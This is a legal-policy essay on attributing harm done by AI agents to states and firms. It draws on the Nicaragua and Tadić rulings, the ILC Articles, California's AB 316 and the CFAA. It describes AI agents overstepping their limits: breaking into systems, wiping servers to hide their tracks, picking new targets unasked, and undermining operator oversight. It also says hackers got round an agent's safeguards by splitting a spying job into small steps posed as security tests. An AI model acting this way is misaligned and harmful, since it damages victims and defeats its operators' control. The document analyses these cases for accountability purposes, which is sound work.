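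The orders were secret. The Senate heard on April 10, 1984 that President Reagan had approved the mining. Seven weeks later, Reagan said on television that Nicaraguan rebels had planted the mines. Edgar Chamorro, a former leader of the FDN, the largest rebel group, swore that the CIA had told the group to claim responsibility for some of the other attacks, though the Court thought this part of his evidence was probably hearsay.

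The Court gave Reagan's denial no weight, and it took a refusal to comment as an admission that the United States "had something to do with the Corinto attack". In October 1983, a reporter had asked Reagan whether the CIA should be helping to plan attacks like that one. He defended covert action in general but would not discuss particular operations.

### The acts that the Contras chose themselves

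Nicaragua also sought to hold the United States responsible for killings, torture and kidnappings that it said the Contras had committed. The Court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, but it refused to attribute these acts to the United States. Even a "preponderant or decisive" part in paying for the rebels, choosing their targets and planning their operations was not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

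By this standard, a café owner could pay his manager, buy her a knife, choose the van and plan the evening, and still not be responsible for what she did to the driver. The Court reasoned that the Contras could commit atrocities without American control. It held them responsible for their own acts and the United States responsible for its own conduct towards Nicaragua, so it never decided whether the alleged atrocities had happened.

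Some of the evidence suggested tighter control. Chamorro said that in 1983 the CIA told the rebels not to destroy farms and crops, and that in 1984 it told them the opposite. If he was right, the CIA could restrain the rebels when it wanted to, though that does not show that it wanted civilians killed. Chamorro was also giving evidence for Nicaragua after breaking with the rebels.

The Court also noted that the Contras had kept fighting after Congress cut off military aid in October 1984, which suggested that they were not completely dependent on the United States. Five months after the judgment, the Iran-Contra affair revealed that White House staff had been helping to replace that aid. The Court knew that private donors were helping the rebels with the government's knowledge, but apparently did not know how much of that help officials were organising. The secrecy therefore probably made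 the Contras look more independent than they were. It may not have changed the result, since the Court thought even decisive support was not enough to make the United States responsible for the Contras' acts.

### The manual

In 1983 the CIA gave the FDN a manual on psychological warfare. It warned the rebels against indiscriminate violence, but also advised them to "neutralize" selected judges, police and officials in front of an assembled crowd, and to hire professional criminals for particular "jobs".

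A congressional committee blamed negligence, finding that the manual was originally meant to moderate the rebels' behaviour and that almost nobody at the CIA except its author had paid attention to it. Chamorro said he had some of the worst pages torn out of about 2,000 copies before he distributed them.

The International Court of Justice found that the people responsible for the manual already knew of allegations that the Contras were abusing civilians, so they could foresee what readers might do with its advice. The Court's summary of the judgment, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*, records a vote of fourteen to one that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law. In the same vote, the Court declined to treat any violations that followed as acts of the United States.

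A state that encourages an atrocity may therefore be legally responsible for the encouragement but not for the atrocity. In the payoff model, legal blame for the act is likely after an order and unlikely after a hint, although the hint brings a smaller charge of its own.

Reagan's denial failed in court. The Court held, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua, and that it owed reparations. But losing had little effect on his government. The United States rejected the judgment and never paid, and Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991.

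### A looser test for organised groups

The UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY (1999), thought the World Court's test was too strict. The tribunal was hearing an appeal in the case against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against civilians. Some of the charges applied only in a war between states, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Yugoslavia.

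The judges held that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough to make a state responsible for the group's acts. A state has this control if, besides sending money and weapons, it coordinates the group's military activity or helps plan it in general. It need not order any particular crime. The judges reasoned that members of such a group normally follow its rules and commanders, so a state that controls the group as a whole is responsible for what they do, even if they disobey the state's instructions.

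The tribunal kept a stricter rule for individuals and loosely assembled groups, holding the state responsible only if it gave specific instructions for the act or publicly approved it afterwards. But the judges added an exception. In their example, a government asks a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat, and he seriously mistreats the diplomat instead. The government is responsible because it gave him the job.

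The judges wrote that states might otherwise "easily shelter behind" the lack of specific instructions. People who warn of deniable escalation by AI agents have much the same concern.

The World Court considered the looser "overall control" test in 2007, when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide, and called it "unpersuasive" as a way of attributing a paramilitary group's acts to a state. It allowed that the test might help to decide whether a war is international. The Court did not attribute the killings at Srebrenica to Serbia, but it found that Serbia had still broken the law by failing in its duty to prevent the genocide there. Cassese (2007), one of the Tadić judges, examined the ruling in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*.

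### The Articles on State Responsibility

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out general rules on attribution in 2001. The rules are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only took note of them that December, but courts often rely on them. The table paraphrases four of them from an unofficial copy of the text, the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001).

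| Article | When the act counts as the state's |
|---|---|
| 4 | An organ of the state, such as a ministry, court or army, carried it out |
| 7 | An organ acting in its official capacity carried it out, even if it exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions |
| 8 | Private persons carried it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control |
| 11 | The state later acknowledged the act and adopted it as its own |

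A 1926 case that the ICTY cites shows why Article 7 is needed. A Mexican official ordered soldiers to protect some Americans from a mob, but the soldiers joined the mob and the Americans died. Mexico argued that the soldiers had disobeyed orders. A claims commission rejected this defence because soldiers who loot or injure people are always disobeying some rule, so a government that could plead disobedience would never be liable for such acts.

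Article 11 covers cases like the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The World Court found that the students who stormed the embassy had not initially acted for Iran, so Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. Once its leaders endorsed the occupation and told the students to continue, the occupation became Iran's own act.

A victim must show both that the act is attributable to a state and that it breached an obligation. Spying between states may not be a breach, since international law has no general ban on it. Destroying another government's property is much easier to call a breach.

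### An AI agent run by a ministry, a contractor or a firm

Suppose a government wants to know what a neighbouring country will accept in trade talks. Someone asks an AI agent to find out and lets it choose the method. The agent breaks into the neighbour's trade ministry, copies the negotiating papers and then wipes the servers to hide its tracks, though nobody told it to break in or wipe anything.

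If the government's intelligence ministry ran the agent, Article 4 applies because the ministry is a state organ. If a junior officer had wiped the servers, Article 7 would stop the government from avoiding responsibility by arguing that he had exceeded his authority. The government's position should arguably be no better if the ministry used software instead.

The government's position is stronger if it hired a contractor, because Article 8 then requires instructions, direction or control. If officials told the contractor to break in, the break-in is the state's act, but the government could still dispute whether the wiping is too. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001) distinguishes acts that are integral to an operation the state directed from incidental acts that escaped its control. The victim would say that covering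 one's tracks is part of any break-in, and would probably have the better argument.

Officials who asked the contractor only to answer the question most resemble the café owner who wants his customers back. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives private persons lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. A government facing the World Court would cite that commentary, while its victim would cite the Tadić judges' example of the detective, which supports the opposite conclusion. The government's case would be weaker if its own law had given the contractor official powers, because Article 7 would then apply to the contractor as well.

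If a private firm ran the agent for its own purposes, the agent's act does not count as the state's unless the state adopts it. But if officials knew what the firm's agents were doing and let them continue, the victim could still accuse the state of failing to stop them, as the United States accused Iran after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran.

### Whether software is only a tool

The simplest way to apply these rules is to treat an AI agent as a tool, like a missile. When officials launch a missile, the launch is their act and the state is responsible for it, so the question of whether the missile exceeded its instructions doesn't arise. On this view, a ministry's AI agent needs no legal status of its own, and its choice of method is part of how the ministry's equipment works.

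Lawyers who think a gap remains can point out that Articles 7 and 8 were written for people. Article 7 covers an organ that exceeds its authority, and Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons". An AI agent is neither an official who can disobey nor a person whom a state can instruct in the legal sense. If courts instead compared agents to the Contras, a state could provide the model, the computers and the target list and still deny controlling the particular operation. That comparison seems poor, because the Contras had opposed the Nicaraguan government before the CIA helped them and had their own reasons to fight, whereas an agent would be in the neighbour's network only because someone had launched it.

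A more serious gap is that treating the agent as a tool does not establish what the state meant to do, and whether an act breaches a particular rule can depend on that. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. Both governments agreed that the missile was India's, but Pakistan did not respond as it might have to a deliberate strike. A ministry could likewise accept that an agent was its own, apologise for what happened to the servers and deny that it had attacked anyone.

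Treating an AI agent as a tool also links its acts only to whoever operated it. If that was a contractor, the victim still has to connect the contractor to the state. The law is therefore fairly clear when a ministry runs its own agents, so a government that wants to disown what they do has good reason to let someone else run them.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

On November 13, 2025, the AI company Anthropic said it had disrupted a spying campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had used the agent to target 30 organisations in technology, finance and government, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*.

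Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The agent explored networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected passwords. People made the high-level decisions, such as which organisations to attack and when to extract the stolen data.

Several outside experts doubted the estimate. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found 90 percent hard to believe because the agent had made mistakes, including invented passwords, that people reportedly had to correct. She called the operation a hybrid of AI and human direction. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but thought the account probably overstated the agent's independence. He noted that the attackers compromised only a minority of their targets. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought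 the attacks themselves were trivial but that it was new for an AI to handle so much of the coordination. Anthropic had mixed incentives, since the story promoted its model as powerful but also showed how easily criminals could misuse it.

China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without evidence and said that China opposes hacking.

Exactly how much of the work the agent did matters little for attribution. The CIA's hired raiders carried out the attacks on Nicaragua's oil installations, but the World Court attributed the attacks to the United States because Americans had helped plan and direct them. If Chinese officials chose the 30 targets, the campaign was China's act, even if the agent did nearly all of the work.

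The agent in this campaign also inferred very little about what its principals wanted. It did not work out that they would like somebody hacked, and the hackers had to hide this from it by splitting the job into small steps and presenting them as legitimate security tests. As far as the published account shows, the agent went beyond its instructions only by making mistakes.

China denied that it was behind the hacking at all, which was false if Anthropic is right. It did not claim that its agent had gone too far, so its denial had nothing to do with the agent's initiative. This was the kind of state denial that the National Security Council prescribed for the CIA in 1948.

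The two kinds of denial are hard to combine, because a government that says its agent exceeded instructions has to admit that the agent was its own. It would normally admit this only after its initial denial had failed.

### Attacks that leave fewer records

Anthropic could study the 2025 campaign because the hackers used its service, which left records. An AI company gets no such records when hackers run a model on their own computers. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) reports that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had installed models locally, where outsiders cannot read the group's instructions to them.

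Il Foglio also describes an attack on Taiwan's government in early July 2026 that used open-source tools. In twelve waves, agents mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel files. The attackers may have had links to China. Taiwan named no culprit when it confirmed the intrusion in mid-August, so a state behind the attack would not have had to deny anything.

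Security researchers at Unit 42 observed a separate session in which a model failed to exploit a weakness, judged the target to be of little value and looked for a better one, although no human had asked it to change targets. This is some evidence that an agent already hacking one target may choose another on its own. The agent's operator could truthfully say that they had not picked the second target, but this is a weak defence for someone who was already attacking the first.

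### What an unbelieved denial can buy

Cormac and Aldrich argue that covert action has survived the decline of plausible deniability because leaders have learned to use denials that few people believe. When Russian soldiers without insignia appeared in Crimea in 2014, most governments could guess who had sent them, but Moscow's denials still left other countries arguing over what exactly was happening and how to respond.

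The political scientist Austin Carson explains in *Secret Wars* (2018) why the victim of a covert attack may help keep it secret. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. American intelligence knew, but Washington kept quiet. If the public had learned that the two powers were already shooting at each other, both governments would have found it harder to keep the war limited.

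In the payoff model, deniability lowers the chance that others blame the principal. A denial that others don't believe instead reduces what the principal loses when blamed. Suppose a state gains 10 from hacking a rival. If it admitted the act, the rival would feel forced to retaliate, and the state would lose 40, for a net payoff of −30. If it denies the act, the rival is still 90 percent sure who did it but can settle for sanctions that inflict a loss of only 8. The state's average payoff is then 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8.

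Both sides have avoided something worse. But the hacker has learned that it gains from the attack, and it will attack again next month unless the rival makes doing so less worthwhile. These figures are invented, but the problem is general. A victim who accepts a false excuse to prevent escalation makes the next attack more attractive, especially if agents make it cheap to launch.

Carson's example also depended on two governments that could keep a secret. In 2025 a private company published the accusation against China. Once an accusation is public, the victim's government can less easily pretend that it noticed nothing.

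### Uninstructed "control incidents"

On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. The guidance calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order told agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

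The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident". According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it means that one or more agents took significant uninstructed actions that undermined their operator's means of overseeing them or the limits, explicit or implicit, that the operator had set on the task. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore treat an action as instructed if an outsider caused it by planting commands in the text the agent reads.

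This definition covers harm done by an agent with no hostile person behind it. It also covers cases in which the operator never wrote down a rule, as may have happened with the Medicare intrusion. The tyre slashing in the café example would qualify too, if the manager were an AI agent. The owner never told her to slash the tyres, and he can say that leaving other people's property alone was an implicit limit.

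That makes the word "implicit" useful to dishonest operators, who can claim after any embarrassing act that they had an unwritten rule against it. The definition depends on what the operator directed, so an act can meet it whether the operator hoped for it or was horrified by it. A government could also blame a hijacker, which would put the event outside the definition but work equally well as an excuse.

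The guidance is more useful for the evidence it asks operators to produce. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should define in advance what each agent may do, preserve models and test environments for investigators to study, and work with independent auditors. The agencies also want operators to share details with the government, and with the public as early as feasible. An operator who had recorded a narrow task before an attack could support a claim of accident much better than one who described the task afterwards.

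Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes that countries share a standard record of incidents in which an AI agent goes beyond its assignment. The record would include the original assignment, the tools the agent had, what it did beyond the assignment and the evidence for calling the act uninstructed. The article warns against relying on the agent's own explanation in place of network logs and accounts from the people affected. A government with something to hide could leave the assignment blank or invent one, but the victim's logs might contradict an invented assignment.

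In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company objects that NIST's guidance addresses only the organisations running the agents. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four leading AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and says about half the incidents reached an outside party. His company has an interest in selling protection to such victims, but he is right that a victim needs records the operator cannot edit.

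### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel could help a government tell an accident from an attack, mainly through the timing of messages. If a state reports its own agent's intrusion before the victim notices it, the victim has a chance to shut the agent out, which a state that meant to spy would rarely want.

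Suppose half of all intrusions by state-run agents are accidents, and operators report 60 percent of these before the victim finds them. Also suppose that attackers falsely report an accident early in 5 percent of cases, and otherwise claim one only after the victim catches them. An intrusion reported early then has about a 92 percent chance of being an accident, compared with about 30 percent for one explained only after the victim finds it.

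An honest but slow government would therefore look like an attacker. India acknowledged its stray missile only after Pakistan had announced the incident, and Pakistan complained about the delay. AI companies have been much slower, as OpenAI was over the Medicare breach. A government also cannot use the channel to report an intrusion it has not noticed. TechRadar reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

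States will also use the channel to make false excuses. A state could copy the files it wants, then call the other capital and express regret that one of its agents had overstepped. For the reasons Carson gives, the victim might accept this explanation without believing it, and a crisis between two nuclear powers might pass. But if the state gives the same explanation every few months, the intrusions no longer count as accidents, because even if the excuse is true, the state knows by then what its agents tend to do and has launched them anyway.

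The victim can accept that the damage was an accident and still demand compensation, which makes the excuse less valuable. If a ministry's agent is the ministry's tool, the state should pay for the wiped servers whether or not it wanted them wiped. Claiming an accident could still help the state avoid retaliation.

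## California's ban on the defence that the AI acted on its own

Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316, by the Democratic assembly member Maggy Krell, has barred defendants in the state's courts from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Those courts can make a firm pay a judgment, whereas a government can ignore one, as the United States did after Nicaragua sued it.

### What the law removes and what it keeps

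The rule, in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to a law firm's note, Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, this includes the maker of the underlying model, a company that customises it and the business that uses it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) says the definition of AI covers search engines and social media algorithms as well as the most advanced models.

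Defendants keep their other defences and can still offer evidence about causation (whether their conduct led to the harm), foreseeability (whether a careful person would have expected it) and comparative fault (how much others are to blame). The plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim.

Suppose the café owner had used an AI agent to win back his lunch customers, and it had wrecked the food van's ordering system. He could no longer defend himself by arguing that the agent decided to do it, but he could still argue that nobody would have expected advertising software to attack a van's ordering system. The two arguments are similar enough that judges may struggle to separate them.

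The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) predicts that defendants will argue that an AI acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". Yet the amendments it describes expressly allow evidence about foreseeability. One possible reading is that defendants may argue about what they could have known, but may not use the AI's independence as a defence in itself.

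No reported ruling appears to have applied the section yet. Before AB 316 passed, companies facing claims over AI relied on other arguments, such as free speech or the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, and the new law does not affect those arguments.

### The arguments in the legislature

The bill's sponsors worried that victims would have nobody to sue. In *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor, the Children's Advocacy Institute wrote that an AI has no bank account or liability insurance. It compared the developer or user of an AI to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't shift the blame to the dog. The sponsors also thought that companies would be more careful if they expected to pay, and that without a clear rule the courts might take decades to settle the question.

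Supporters of the ban could offer only one prominent example of the defence. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that the defence would have worked in California either.

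TechNet, a group of technology executives, said the bill risked making companies strictly liable, that is, liable even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also feared that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI had behaved. Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, expected the bill to discourage investment. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that plaintiffs would have to prove as much as before, and on September 2, 2025 the Senate added the list of defences that remain available.

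The sponsors told the governor that this had ended the opposition. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence* (2025) still lists TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce as opponents, but it records their positions as of the day of the amendments, so they may have dropped their objections afterwards. The final votes were 38–0 in the Senate and 78–0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

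In the payoff model, even a small rise in q, the chance of blame for an act the owner did not order, can make leaving the method to the agent a losing choice. With the earlier numbers, an increase from 0.15 to 0.25 would turn a gain of 2.5 into a loss of 1.5. But AB 316 probably raises q by less than that, because courts would probably have rejected the defence anyway.

### The older rules and whose mind they look at

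AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new right to sue, so a victim still needs another rule that makes the principal liable.

| Rule | When the principal is liable | Whose state of mind matters |
|---|---|---|
| Employer liability | An employee commits a legal wrong within the scope of the job | The employee's, if the wrong requires intent |
| Ratification | The principal learns of an agent's act and adopts it as his own | The principal's, after the act |
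| Negligence | The principal fails to take reasonable care and foreseeable harm follows | Nobody's; the test is what a careful person would have done |
| Wilful blindness (a way of proving knowledge) | The principal suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it | The principal's |

Employers may have to pay for harm a worker does even if they were careful and had forbidden the act. In 1946, California's Supreme Court held a building contractor liable because one of its workers had thrown a hammer at another firm's employee in a quarrel about the job. The café owner could therefore have to pay for the slashed tyres, although he might argue that slashing them was no part of a manager's job.

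This rule is hard to extend to software because it makes an employer liable for a wrong that somebody else committed. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, and therefore not as an agent. If a court compared an AI to an employee, the AI's owner might claim that the AI had acted outside its duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised that possibility but did not resolve it. A court might reject the claim because it amounts to the banned defence that the AI acted on its own.

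Ratification has a similar problem because it also requires an agent whose act the principal can adopt. But a firm that learns of a break-in and keeps using the stolen files will find it hard to claim that it objected.

Negligence fits AI agents best because it doesn't require intent. The California Assembly gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on its navigation software, which then speeds up at a road closure and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian has to show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it by not testing properly, and that the breach caused the injury, which did real damage. Under AB 316, the company can't argue in its defence that the AI "decided" to accelerate.

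The leading modern case on wilful blindness is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), in which a company copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Carelessness is not enough, and neither is knowing of a serious risk.

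Those conditions protect many principals who use vague instructions. An owner who tells an agent to win back his customers, and never thinks about how, is not wilfully blind. He probably is wilfully blind if he suspects that the agent is breaking into other people's systems and switches off its logs to avoid finding out.

### Prosecutors need a person who knew

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. AB 316 does not affect prosecutions under the CFAA, because it is a state rule for lawsuits by people who have been harmed.

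After AI agents broke into several organisations in 2026, US officials did not seem eager to prosecute the developers. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* reports that FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that his bureau should pursue people who created such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

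Former Justice Department lawyers disagreed about how far the law reaches. Kiran Raj thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies had intended the attacks, and doubted that courts would attribute an agent's intention to its developer. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, said that the department had laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and that it might want to make an example of one.

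Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson (2026) in an interview for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present law. Under the department's policy, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The law does treat the two differently. An employee who knowingly broke in would be guilty, and prosecutors could usually charge her employer too if she had acted at least partly for its benefit. They charged eBay on this basis for what its security team did. When an AI agent breaks in, there may be no guilty employee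 whose knowledge the law can attribute to the firm.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company could say it hadn't known its agents might do this. He thinks that after several incidents, a repetition is at least "knowing". But a developer who knows that its agents sometimes hack doesn't necessarily know that one of them will break into a particular company at a particular time. Kajunju's argument works better for negligence or recklessness, which depend on risk. Still, a developer that launches enough agents may be almost certain that one of them will attack somebody.

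Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply the CFAA to an operator who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. It is unclear how software can be reckless. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley more sensibly describes the idea as liability for people who design or deploy agents recklessly.

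### A competitor's listing

Suppose a firm sells kettles on an online marketplace, where a competitor's listing attracts most of the buyers. The firm's sales director tells a rented AI agent to "deal with" the listing. The agent could take better photographs of the firm's own kettles, or report a false claim in the listing to the marketplace. Instead, it guesses the password to the competitor's website and deletes the product pages. Repairs and lost sales cost the competitor $60,000.

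| Claim or charge | If an employee had done it | AI agent, without AB 316 | AI agent, with AB 316 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil claim for negligence | The firm is liable if it supervised her carelessly | The firm can argue that the agent's choice was an independent cause, but will probably fail | The firm cannot argue this; it can still dispute foreseeability and blame others |
| Civil claim based on employer liability | The firm is liable if she acted within the scope of her job | Uncertain, because an AI is not an employee | Still uncertain |
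| Civil claim under the CFAA | Her knowledge may count as the firm's | The competitor must show that someone at the firm knew | No change |
| Criminal charge under the CFAA | Prosecutors can charge her, and probably the firm | Prosecutors must show that someone at the firm knew | No change |

The competitor's best claim is negligence. The competitor could argue that the director gave an agent a vague and rather hostile instruction and tools that could break into websites, and set no limits. The firm would reply that it had no reason to expect a break-in. That reply was stronger before the summer of 2026, when break-ins by agents at other companies were widely reported. It would also be stronger if the director had told the agent to stay out of other people's systems and had kept a record of that instruction.

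Prosecutors would have a harder time, because "deal with" could be a hint but has plenty of innocent meanings, and the director may have wanted only better photographs. They would look for evidence from before the order, such as a message praising the agent for breaking into another rival's site. Even with such a message, they would have to convince a jury that he knew the agent would do it again.

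His position would get worse if the competitor complained and he left the agent running. A law firm's advisory on Mondaq describes a civil case in which Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser that shopped for customers through their password-protected accounts. The customers had agreed, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. The judge thought Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered a halt, though the order is on hold while Perplexity appeals. The judge focused on Amazon's refusal rather than on whether a person had directed each visit. After such a warning, a principal can't easily claim he didn't know the access was unauthorised.

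An AI agent therefore protects the kettle firm from prosecution better than a human employee does. If nobody can prove what the director meant, he may be equally safe in both cases, but only the employee could be convicted and make the firm guilty too. In a negligence suit, the agent gives the firm little more protection than a careless employee would.

### When developer and user blame each other

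The kettle firm can't blame the AI, but it can blame the AI's developer. It might say that the developer trained the agent to persist after a refusal and failed to stop it from guessing passwords. The developer might answer that the firm gave a reckless order and switched off a safeguard. AB 316 allows both arguments because they concern what people and companies did.

Suppose a jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the developer and 40 percent to the firm. If each pays only its own share, the firm owes $24,000, and the competitor never recovers the other $36,000 if the developer is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the competitor can collect the full $60,000 from either the developer or the firm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that this rule applies in certain contexts, including strict product liability, and that courts might extend it to AI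 applications they regard as products.

The firm and the developer can also agree in advance which of them will bear such losses. Their contract doesn't bind the competitor, but it may affect who has a reason to be careful. If the developer has promised to cover all the losses, the sales director has less reason to worry about what "deal with" might mean.

Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts at a congressional event in October expected more difficulty with openly available models that several parties have modified. A victim might be unable to prove whose change made the agent dangerous. A firm that wanted to avoid some of the blame might prefer such a model, though a court might consider it careless to use one untested.

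### Proposals to adapt agency law

Some legal scholars think courts can solve much of this without treating an AI as a person. Daniel Gervais and John Nay call AI systems "phantom agents" because they act in ways that affect people's rights but can't bear responsibility. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, Gervais and Nay propose that courts could treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, just as they already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. Courts could then hold a person or firm responsible for that conduct.

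Gervais and Nay suggest that courts look at five things:

- how far the system went beyond what a human had directed
- how persistently it pursued its goal past obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- where someone had deployed it, for example in a high-risk setting

The kettle agent would score highly on the first two factors, since nobody told it to break in and it got past a password. Its initiative would then help the competitor's case, whereas under the barred defence it would have excused the firm. But the five factors alone do not settle whether the developer or the firm should pay. They are also a poor basis for imprisoning the sales director if he really wanted only better photographs.

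Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin assume the opposite, that AI systems are "risky agents without intentions". They want courts to judge the people who use such systems by objective standards such as reasonable care, and would not let anyone lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. This is close to ordinary negligence law, and a court could apply it without ruling on the software's intent.

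A stricter rule would make a firm answer for its AI agents as it does for its employees, whether or not it was careless. TechNet's complaint about strict liability was weak against AB 316, which lets a careful firm defend itself, but it has some force against this stricter rule. A café owner can interview a manager, call her last employer and watch how she treats people, but he cannot inspect how a developer trained the agent he rents. The agent may do something that nobody in his position could have foreseen.

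The same objection applies to employees, yet the law has long made employers pay for some acts they could not have prevented. If a firm has to pay for a break-in by an employee but not for one by its software, it has a reason to use software for the tasks most likely to lead to such acts. Making the developer share the cost would be fairer to the café owner, because the developer knows more about the agent and can change it.

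Strict liability would make denials much less useful, as would Healey's proposal to hold nations responsible for cyber attacks from their territory. But a firm that had tried to prevent an attack would pay as much as one that had hoped for it. Insurance could spread the cost, and the panel that Keith covered discussed making it compulsory for catastrophic AI risks. Insurers would have good reason to charge more to firms that give their agents vague instructions such as "deal with it".
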